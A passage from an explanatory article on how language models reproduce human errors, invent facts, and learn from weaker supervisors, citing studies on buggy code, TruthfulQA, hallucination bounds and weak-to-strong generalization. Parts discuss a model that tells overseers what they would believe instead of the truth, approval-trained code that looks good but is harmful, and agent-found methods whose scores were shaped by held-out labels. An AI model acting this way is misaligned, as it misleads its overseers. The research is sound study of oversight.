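| one faulty | 66.7% | 28.3% |
| three faulty | 99.2% | 39.7% |

A model at the floor reproduces the last column when sampled at a temperature of 1. After three faulty functions, a model that kept writing bugs at the careful programmers' rate of 5% would be more useful, but its loss in predicting whether the next function has a bug would be 0.55 nats higher.

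The example also shows how the gap can grow while all the code improves. A small model may be unable to tell faulty functions from correct ones, so it adds bugs at the average rate of 12% after either prompt. If it has the skill to solve 10% of the problems, it gets 8.8% right after either one. A larger model that recognises the bugs and has the skill to solve half the problems gets 46.5% right after correct functions and 30.1% after faulty ones. Both scores are higher than the small model's, but they are now 16 points apart.

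In this example the next function is still more likely to be correct than faulty, so a low temperature would remove most of the bugs. But the gap in the Codex experiment appeared at a low temperature of 0.2, which suggests that at some points in the code the wrong token was about as probable as the right one, or more so.

A prompt can also lead the model to imitate a more truthful author. The largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 58.1% of the TruthfulQA questions after a prompt that encouraged truthfulness and 12.5% after one that encouraged falsehood. But the first prompt worked mainly by making the model more evasive. With that prompt, 21.4% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 18.2% with the standard prompt.

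### How often models repeat known bugs

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) collected 16,899 places in Java projects where someone had written a faulty statement and later corrected it. They gave each model the code before the statement, had the model continue it, and counted how often the result matched the original bug and how often it matched the correction.

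| Model | Parameters | Original bug | Correction | Bugs per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder | 160 million | 3,429 | 1,635 | 2.10 |
| PolyCoder | 2.6 billion | 3,924 | 2,096 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen | 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen | 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 1.30 |
| Codex Cushman | about 12 billion | 3,775 | 1,833 | 2.06 |
| Codex Davinci | about 175 billion | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |

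Larger models repeated more of the bugs, but in every family the number of corrections grew faster. The study covers only places where a person had already made a mistake, and it shows that models tend to make the same mistake there. Such bugs occur about once in 1,600 lines, so these figures do not mean that two-thirds of the models' code is faulty.

The repeated bugs were also hard for people to notice. Bugs that Codex reproduced had gone unfixed for a median of 265 commits, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fixed version. Codex gave its buggy and correct completions similar probabilities, so its confidence was little help in telling them apart.

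Jesse and colleagues then added an automatically generated comment before each statement. For Codex Davinci, the number of corrections rose from 2,267 to 5,149, and the ratio of bugs to corrections fell from 1.96 to 1.03. Part of this gain may have come from comments that revealed the fix, since they described the corrected code. But comments based on the buggy code also lowered Codex Davinci's ratio, to about 1.56. This fits the idea that commented code resembles the work of more careful authors. However, these misleading comments raised the ratio for every PolyCoder and CodeGen model, so the explanation does not hold for all models.

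In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, a follow-up on newer models, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code leading up to 546 known bugs in Java projects and examined the next line each model wrote. The models reproduced the bug about as often as they wrote the correction. GPT-4o, a general model OpenAI released in 2024, reproduced the bug exactly in 27.8% of cases and the correction exactly in 27.7%. For GPT-4, the figures were 10.8% and 12.3%. On comparable lines with no known bug, GPT-4 matched the original 29.9% of the time.

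The bugs come from Defects4J, a widely used public collection, and Guo and colleagues take the exact matches as a sign that the models had memorised code from these projects. If so, the even split may mean that the training data contained both versions. Generating several completions and keeping the one most similar to the rest did not significantly reduce the errors, which is to be expected if the errors are systematic. Models that reason at length before answering did well, but the researchers considered them too slow to suggest code as a programmer types.

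### Invented facts

Models also produce falsehoods that nobody wrote. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, to give Kalai's birthday, but only if known. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible inventions hallucinations, although many also use the word for misconceptions that a model repeats from its training data.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a well-trained base model has to invent facts of this kind at a certain rate, even if its training data contain no errors. They consider arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule could predict from other facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The argument has three steps:

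1. Some of the facts that future documents will mention do not occur in the training data. A standard estimate of their share, which goes back to Alan Turing, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.
2. A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match actual frequencies. It has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has not seen, since otherwise its probabilities for familiar facts would be too high.
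3. Far more of the unseen statements are false than true, and the model can't tell which are which. Nearly all of the reserved probability therefore falls on false statements.

In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of invention ≥ s − m − 300·F/H − 7/√n

Here s is the share of the n training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true facts and H is the number of possible false ones. If half of the lunch reports appear only once, about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes will be invented. The theorem does not imply that models must make errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in the titles of published articles, which usually appear in many places. Models do invent article titles, but for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

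The result assumes, among other things, that every unseen statement has the same expected probability. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this assumption is needed to keep the size of the training set out of the error term. Without it, the bound is uninformative once the training set is large enough.

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They also linked it to the simpler task of telling valid statements from false ones. Roughly, a base model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which its probabilities would misclassify statements in an even mixture of valid and false ones. Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers. If the training data contains 100 million examples, and 20% of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, the formula gives an error rate of at least 18%, minus any miscalibration.

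#### Why these errors are not part of the floor

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model exactly equal to an error-free training distribution would make no errors. Invented facts therefore come from falling short of the floor, whereas repeated misconceptions come from reaching it. Take a named person whose birthday every document gives correctly. The entropy of the date is zero, so a model at the floor knows it. A model that has never seen the date can do no better than spread its probability over 365 days, with a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats, all of it reducible. (The sister's birthday in the earlier example was part of the floor because the context did not identify her.)

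More text helps only if it contains the missing fact, and it also adds new facts that appear just once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of things that appear only once stays about constant as the collection grows. A model may therefore be unable to reach the floor in practice for such facts.

Models also make fewer mistakes of other kinds as they improve. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

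### Changing the target after training

Post-training replaces the original training target. In its simplest form, developers continue training on examples of good answers, and the model moves towards the distribution of those examples. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward r for each answer it writes, often estimated from human ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the base model's distribution p. If the penalty is β·KL(q‖p), the best possible model is

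q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the new target. Answers with high rewards gain probability, however rare they were on the web, and a smaller β gives the rewards more influence.

Moving towards this target can make a model worse at predicting the web, just as the more truthful model in the 70/30 example had a higher loss. OpenAI measured a similar decline in GPT-4, and both papers on invented facts reproduce the results. The model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The theorem applies only to calibrated models, so a model that has become less calibrated could also invent fewer facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid inventing facts altogether by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replying "I don't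 know".

#### Errors in the ratings

The new target includes the raters' mistakes. A common method sets the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log odds that a rater prefers the first. Suppose the base model gives the true answer a probability of 30% and a misconception 70%, and β is 0.1. If raters prefer the true answer 60% of the time, its odds rise by a factor of (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, and its probability rises to 96%. If they prefer it only 40% of the time, its odds fall by the same factor and its probability falls to 0.7%. Training on ratings therefore removes scattered errors but reinforces shared ones, as the low temperature does in chess.

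Checking answers is difficult even for careful people. When an independent reviewer chose between a true and a false answer to 100 of the TruthfulQA questions, they disagreed with Lin and colleagues on 7%. The team also trained versions of GPT-3 to predict their judgements, and the one that predicted truth agreed with them on 90% to 96% of answers from models it had not been trained on. But these automatic raters tended to mark carefully qualified answers as false and longer answers as informative. A model trained to score well with them would probably learn to write long answers and leave out qualifications.

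The raters' task is even harder with code. Chen and colleagues suggested further training on bug-free programs, but noted that most people find such programs very difficult to write. They also warned that a capable model trained on users' approval might produce code that looks good even on careful inspection but is harmful. The section on weaker supervisors covers cases where raters can't judge the answers at all.

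Standard tests can introduce a different error by rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then scores 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing, so training a model to do well on these tests teaches it to guess.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c then expects to score

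c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if c is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so the random guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average. They want to add this rule to the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test for hallucinations would do little to offset the many that reward guessing.

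## Whether predicting human text limits a model to human ability

A model at the floor reproduces the mistakes in its training text, but it may still be more capable than the people who wrote that text. Networks trained on chess games have played better than the players in those games, though mostly by avoiding their scattered blunders. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues more generally that predicting human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. The argument applies to any model that learns by predicting text, not only to OpenAI's GPT series.

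He points out that writing a text and predicting it are different tasks, and that predicting can be much harder. Scientists who write up an experiment report what they found, but a model that predicts the results section needs to know the result in advance. A polished paragraph may have taken hours of revision, while the model has a small, fixed amount of computation for each token. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors writing case histories. They only have to record how an illness developed, but a model needs some understanding of the disease to predict the next line.

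Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. He imagines an actress who knows a man well enough to guess which mistakes he will make and to play him convincingly, mistakes included. This skill does not make her as error-prone as he is.

### A list of prime numbers

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. A line might read "3233, 61, 53". The person writing the line picks two primes and multiplies them, but a model that has seen only "3233" has to find its factors to predict the rest.

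With numbers this small, trial and error is enough. But suppose each prime has 300 digits and the writer picks them at random. A computer can multiply them almost instantly, yet nobody is publicly known to have factored a product of that size. There are about 1.3 × 10^297 primes with 300 digits, so a model that can predict only that one of them comes next has a loss of at least 684 nats on the first prime. The product determines both primes but not their order, so the entropy of the first prime given the product is only ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Almost all of the 684 nats is therefore reducible loss, but to remove it the model has to factor the product, which the writer never had to do because the writer started with the primes.

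The difficulty depends on the order. If the two primes come first, a model only has to multiply them to predict the product. The whole line has the same entropy in either order, about 1,368 nats, because it contains the same random choices. A scaling law fitted to models that can't factor would include the 684 nats in its irreducible loss, which is another way a fitted floor can exceed the entropy.

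*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a general theory of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It separates unpredictable content from structure that the observer can extract and reuse, and it identifies settings in which the observer can learn more than was contained in the process that generated the data. This is compatible with the mathematics of the floor, which implies that two models with identical probabilities match the data equally well but doesn't limit what either has to learn to produce those probabilities.

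Yudkowsky also imagines someone making up nonsense words, and a mind able to give the last of them, "mongo", a probability of 20%. Unlike with the primes, the context may not determine this word. If it doesn't, the uncertainty is part of the floor and no amount of intelligence can reduce it. The same is true of an experimental result that depends on facts missing from the text so far. Reaching the floor takes superhuman skill only where the context determines the answer but people can't work it out.

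### What the replies dispute

Several readers replied to Yudkowsky's essay. Most accepted that human ability does not limit a text predictor, but they disagreed about how much this implies.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, objected to the claim that a GPT's task is harder than being a human. He compared it to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program can win a third of its games by guessing. The difficulty of a perfect score is likewise a poor guide to the ability of a model that is far from one. Christiano thought that matching GPT-4's loss was probably much easier than matching people at human tasks.

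Jan Kulveit made the related objection that human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will report, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard as predicting text perfectly. People and models therefore differ more in their data, design and resource limits than in the difficulty of their tasks. A model with limited capacity would gain little from trying to predict someone's random slips. Kulveit suggested that the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to emulate the process that causes them. If so, the comparison with the actress can fail, because a model that predicts a wrong answer by running the same faulty reasoning need not work out the right one.

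The commenter titotal doubted that even a very advanced model trained only on human chess games could compete with Stockfish, because it would learn to play human chess. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games listed the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when the prompt listed its side as the winner.

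The effect of such an announcement is easy to calculate for a model at the floor. By Bayes' rule,

P(move | win) = P(move) · P(win | move) / P(win)

Suppose players find a brilliant move 1% of the time and win 90% of the games in which they play it, compared with 50% after an ordinary move. Announcing the win raises the probability of the brilliant move only from 1% to 1.8%. The announcement makes better moves more likely, but their probability still depends on how often people play them. titotal's doubt therefore seems justified for ordinary human games, though the calculation doesn't cover what a model might do in situations unlike its training data.

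Christiano also asked whether a model reasons in its own way in order to predict what a person would write, or gets its useful reasoning by predicting what a person would write. Measuring the loss does not show which. He proposed comparing the model's prediction of how a news story will end with the forecast it produces when predicting the words of someone thinking through that question step by step. If the second is more accurate, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use. He expected this to remain a question for experiment until models came close to the limit.

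A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that its title makes a claim about what trained models are, but its argument supports only a claim about the task they are trained on. The reviewer also considered the question academic by 2024, because developers were no longer training models only to predict human text. Post-training does change the target, but the question still matters for how capable a base model is before post-training.

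### Simulators

Yudkowsky ends his essay by saying that GPTs are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors". The word "Simulators" belongs to a rival description, which compares a language model to the laws of physics. A program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, much as physical laws carry a situation forward in time. In this description, the model simulates characters, such as a careless programmer or a patient teacher, who appear in the text and vanish when the scene changes.

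On this view, it makes little sense to judge from a single answer whether the model itself knows a fact. When a student fails an exam, we judge the student and not the laws of physics, which also govern the students who pass. Similarly, a model can produce a character who repeats a misconception after one prompt and a character who corrects it after another. A more accurate simulator would not make every character better informed, because an accurate simulation of a misinformed person includes the misinformation.

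The two descriptions are compatible because "predictor" describes the probabilities that training adjusts, while "simulator" describes the text produced by sampling from those probabilities repeatedly. Neither description implies that the model is limited to the ability of the best writer in its training data. The simulator view also implies that a test of one simulated character can underestimate what the model could produce with a different prompt.

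Neither name describes how a model arrives at its predictions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which selected people for reproduction without making them think about reproduction while doing arithmetic. It also describes work at Anthropic on how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on helical curves in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves. Claude developed this method itself and could not have copied it from a written explanation. Predicting line breaks is only one small task, however, and the finding does not settle Christiano's question for the kinds of reasoning that people do write out.

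### How well people predict text

People are bad at predicting the next token, the task on which language models train. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested 60 people, drawn from their laboratory's staff and advisers and from an online group. Players guessed the next token in a passage from the web, saw the correct answer, and then guessed the one after it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 56% for GPT-3 on the same collection of text. GPT-Neo, with only 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

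Part of the gap arises because models divide text into tokens, some of which are fragments of words. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words. The fragments may have confused people, or the filter may have narrowed the gap by also removing many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

Guessing the single most likely token also differs from what the loss measures. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues devised a second game, in which 54 people compared two candidates at a time. Let r(x) be how many times as likely a person considers token x as the true next token. The probability that this person gives to the true token is then

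P(true token) = 1 / Σ r(x)

where the sum runs over all tokens, including the true one, for which r is 1. If the alternatives together seem 1.5 times as likely as the true token, the sum is 2.5 and the probability is 40%. The researchers estimated the sum from a few alternatives suggested by a small GPT-2 model, and pooled the answers as if all players had the same probabilities.

People again did worse than small language models. This result is less reliable than the first, because players could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand. The method also penalises people who express their confidence badly, even if they have a good sense of what comes next.

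Models surpassed people at predicting the next token long before they matched them at most work. GPT-3 predicted nearly twice as many tokens correctly as the players did, but it was far less truthful than a person on TruthfulQA. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that no reader cares about. People care whether a model can name the country in a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", but the loss gives just as much weight to predicting "rainy" and "capital", as Ward A pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay.

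Good prediction can also come from memory rather than better reasoning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the models' greater general knowledge may confound the comparison, and that a good next-token predictor could still be bad at planning.

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) attribute much of models' advantage over people in predicting text to memory. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare a model's probabilities with reading times. In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. From around 2022 the relationship reversed, because newer models gave high probabilities to words that readers did not find predictable. For example, a model is more likely than most readers to predict "Tupelo" as Elvis Presley's birthplace. A child has typically encountered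 at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained the Llama 3 models on up to 15 trillion. Models can also retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier in a text, and unlike readers, they give the words of a repeated passage probabilities close to one.

In the notation of the first section, a human reader is a predictor q with some KL divergence from the text's distribution. Human writers together produce that distribution, but no single reader can predict it well. A model can therefore have a lower loss than every reader and still be well above the floor.

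### What a model knows and what it writes

The claim that a model is "limited to human ability" might be about what the model must know to come near the floor, what it writes when sampled, or what its developers can get out of it by other means. The claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another.

Suppose a website collects students' answers to new equations, and each correct answer is a whole number from −99 to 99, excluding zero. Students answer correctly 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, they lose a minus sign and give the right number with the wrong sign. The second model in the table gives the correct answer a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other possible answers.

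| Model | Loss on the students' answers (nats) | Wrong answers when sampled at a temperature of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot solve the equations and guesses evenly | 5.29 | 99.5% |
| Solves them but does not expect the lost sign | 1.99 | 1% |
| Solves them and predicts the lost sign (at the floor) | 0.50 | 20% |

Most of the fall in loss comes from learning to solve equations. The last step, from 1.99 to 0.50 nats, comes from learning the mistakes students make. This extra learning raises the rate of wrong answers from 1% in the second model to 20% in the model at the floor.

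The same can happen when the required skill is superhuman. If the writer of the prime list makes a random typing error in one line out of 50, a model at the floor has to factor numbers that no person can factor, but when sampled at a temperature of 1, it still makes typing errors as often as the writer does.

Sampling at a low temperature would remove these scattered typing errors, but not a mistake that most people share. If 60% of students get the sign wrong in a certain kind of equation, the model must still work out the correct answer to predict the other 40%, but its most probable answer will be wrong.

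### Knowing the truth while predicting an error

The example also shows that a model at the floor has to work out both the true answer and the false one if some writers are right, others are wrong, and the context does not reveal which kind is writing. If the context shows that this student always loses the sign, the model can follow the faulty method directly, as Kulveit suggested. If every writer makes the same mistake, the model can reach the floor without learning the truth.

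The most direct evidence that a network can hold such unused knowledge comes from chess. When the network Maia-2 predicted a weak player's blunder, Jiao and colleagues could still read from its internal activity what the player had missed. The network had therefore done much of the necessary analysis before it predicted the bad move.

The evidence discussed so far is less direct for language models. The experiments with Codex and TruthfulQA show that a model's errors with one prompt do not measure what it can do with another. But they do not show that the model represents the right answer while it writes the wrong one, because a different prompt may lead it to compute something different.

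Testing for such a representation in a language model would require a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. High accuracy alone would not show that the classifier detects truth. Suppose researchers test it on 1,000 statements, 950 of which most people judge correctly. A classifier that detects only what most people believe would score 95%. To tell whether a classifier detects truth or common belief, researchers would have to check its answers on the other 50 statements, which most people misjudge.

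The labels for those statements also have to be right. If the people who label them share the misconceptions, a classifier that detects common belief will score 100%, and one that detects the truth will score 95%. The researchers would choose the wrong classifier, much as faulty ImageNet labels favoured the wrong networks. Chess largely avoids this problem, since anyone can check on the board whether a piece is under threat. For disputed facts, someone has to establish the truth independently before the classifier's accuracy can show whether it detects the truth.

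## Strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

Much of post-training relies on human judgements, and people are sometimes wrong about the questions on which developers most want a model's help. The model is then trained to match the judgements people actually make, but developers want the ones people would make if they had the information the model has learned. Below, the supervisor is whoever supplies the labels, and the student is the model trained on them.

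### Honest answers and predicted human answers

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano imagines training a model both to make money and to answer questions about the world. If the model buys a stock because it expects a merger, its makers want it to tell them about the merger when they ask. They train it on questions that people can answer reliably. The model could do well by answering honestly, which means putting what it has worked out about the world into words. It could do equally well by predicting what a person would answer, and the two strategies would give different answers only on questions that people would get wrong.

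The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with a diamond on a pedestal. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, a model that predicts the human viewer's answer reports that the diamond is there, while an honest model reports that it is gone.

Christiano reports that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expect capable models to learn to answer honestly. He gives two reasons to doubt this. First, a model that already has to predict people can reuse that ability to answer questions, but to answer honestly, it may have to learn a new way to translate its internal representations into language. Second, when the labels contain predictable mistakes, a model that predicts what people would say gets a lower loss than one that answers honestly.

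To see the size of this advantage, suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. The students below are able to answer every question correctly. The honest student always gives the true answer a probability of 80%, the single confidence level that best fits the supervisor's labels. The predicting student matches the supervisor's probabilities exactly, so its loss is at the floor. It outputs whichever answer it gives the higher probability.

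| When the supervisor is wrong | Loss of honest student (nats) | Loss of predicting student (nats) | Accuracy of predicting student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time on every question | 0.500 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 65% of the time on the hardest quarter of questions, 5% on the rest | 0.500 | 0.311 | 75% |
| Always on the hardest fifth, never on the rest | 0.500 | 0 | 80% |

If the errors are random, the two students are identical, and choosing the more probable answer removes the errors. In the other rows, the predicting student has the lower loss because it has learned where the supervisor errs. In the middle row, it is less accurate than its supervisor because it always gets wrong the questions that the supervisor gets wrong 65% of the time. An honest student could reduce its loss by being less confident on the hard questions, but it would have to favour the wrong answers to reach the floor.

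In a reply to a comment, Christiano suggests penalising a model only when its answer is unambiguously worse than an alternative. This would avoid rewarding exact imitation of people, but he thinks it still has many problems.

### Small models as supervisors

Testing which kind of answering a model learns is hard if nobody can judge better than the supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by using a small language model in place of the human. They trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and then trained larger models on those labels. They also trained the larger models on correct labels to see how well they could do. All were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

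Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 80%, the student scores 86% and the ceiling is 95%, the student has recovered 6 of the 15 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 40% of the gap. A student that copied the supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

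| Task | Gap recovered | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, turned into yes-or-no questions | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | falls |
| Human preferences between chatbot replies | about 10%, almost never over 20% | little improvement |

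Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes, but the results were worst on preference data, which developers use to shape a chatbot's behaviour. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model without any puzzle training. Training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, improved the chess results but helped little on the language tasks and not at all on preferences.

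### How students came to copy the errors

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. The student was learning to reproduce the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual examples, since it had not yet trained on any example twice.

Stopping training when the student's accuracy on correct labels peaked would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on preferences and 15 on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, since nobody would need the weak supervisor if correct labels were available. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out examples captured only about a third of that gain on the language tasks.

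Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its student agrees with it on 90. At least 10 of those agreements must be on questions the supervisor got wrong, so the student repeats at least half of the supervisor's 20 errors.

Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. They expect that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit the labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. The gains therefore come from students that have not reached the floor.

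#### Errors made to order

To test whether the type of error matters, Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it processed science questions. The supervisors could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than they were. When the researchers instead took correct labels and flipped some at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

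They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because it learned the supervisor's systematic errors but not the random ones.

The most extreme test added the supervisor's verdict to the text of each question, so the student only had to repeat it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

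#### Better information inside than in the answers

A student that copies errors can still hold more accurate information than its answers show. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier to predict the answer from a large model's final activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time with the original model and 78% after the model had trained on a weak supervisor's labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The classifier noticeably outperformed the answers of students trained only on weak labels, but unlike them it needed correct labels.

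### Adding confidence to the training target

Burns and colleagues found a way to reduce copying without correct labels. They trained the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's answer

The method rounds the student's answer to 0 or 1 and raises its weight, α, from zero to at most 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives the true answer a probability of 10%, but the student favours it. With α at 0.75, the target probability for the true answer is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, or 77.5%, so the student can keep its answer. If the student also favours the wrong answer, the target is 2.5%, so the method reinforces the student's mistakes too.

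For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It worked mainly by reducing the student's agreement with the supervisor's errors. In a few cases, the student matched the truth more closely than the labels it had trained on. Smaller students did slightly worse with the added term.

The method also relied on knowing that half of the answers should be "yes", which the researchers used to set the rounding threshold. It offered little protection when the question included the supervisor's verdict, recovering only about 5% of the gap on average.

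### When a student can correct its supervisor

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) argues that a student corrects its supervisor's errors when it can't reproduce them without making others. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one film review but correctly labels many similar ones. A student that treats similar reviews alike can repeat the mistake only by getting many of the others wrong, which would raise its loss on the supervisor's labels.

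They tested this with a crude supervisor that called a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. Their student used a pretrained language model's representation of the whole review, since a student that only counted words could learn the same rule and correct nothing. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five training runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35% in its worst run. The researchers had used paraphrases to measure how closely the mislabelled reviews were tied to correctly labelled ones, and found a much weaker connection for positive reviews, so the theory had indicated that correction might fail there.

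Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a guarantee for tasks where the answer is a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student's error and the supervisor's error are average squared distances from the truth, and the misfit is the student's average squared distance from the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

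The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The truth, the supervisor and the student are the corners of a triangle, and training moves the student to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also reachable, and so is every blend of two reachable points, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. The student's squared distances to the truth and to the supervisor then add up to no more than the squared distance between the supervisor and the truth, which is the supervisor's error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to classification and cross-entropy loss in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*.

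The student's gain over its supervisor comes from failing to fit some of the supervisor's labels. A student flexible enough to reproduce every label has a misfit of zero and no guaranteed gain. The conditions for the guarantee hold most naturally when developers retrain only a model's last layer, and less so when they retrain the whole model. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different framework, where training on weak labels does not converge on the truth even with unlimited data.

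#### Which errors pass through

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. For a simple class of students, they split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. The student inherits the first part and filters out the second. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, and the student's error is either 3 or 6, depending on which part contains most of the supervisors' error. The student can have a larger error than its supervisors because it may also be unable to represent some of the truth.

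They also prove that unlabelled data can't always show whether training on a supervisor's labels will help. In their example, two truths are compatible with the same observations, and training on one supervisor's labels reduces the squared error by 3 under one truth but increases it by 1 under the other. Comparing supervisors reveals where they differ, but not an error they all share. Protein sequences are similarly ambiguous because they fit more than one account of fitness and ancestry. In the supervisor setting, a limited number of correct labels can resolve the ambiguity, because the student needs to learn only a few numbers about the truth.

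*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If this trend continues, using one model to supervise another would do less to correct the other's mistakes.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, that a stronger student often did worse than its supervisor when the kind of data changed. They then trained the student on labels from several supervisors and let it learn how much weight to give each. On the changed data, this method outperformed the alternatives they tested by over 30%, and the more accurate supervisors received more weight.

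Another approach is to use fewer of the supervisor's labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a classifier to identify questions that the student could already answer, and used the student's own answers as the labels for those. This consistently beat the methods they compared it with on three tests. Like the confidence term, it replaces part of the training target with the student's predictions.

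The largest reported improvement came from AI agents that searched for better training methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment with two open Qwen models, a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

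The agents could submit their attempts to a server for scoring. Calculating the gap recovered requires correct labels, so those labels influenced the choice of methods even though the student never trained on them. This resembles using correct labels to decide when to stop training. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished on a production model, so the methods may have been specific to the experiment's models and data.

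### Raters who prefer agreement

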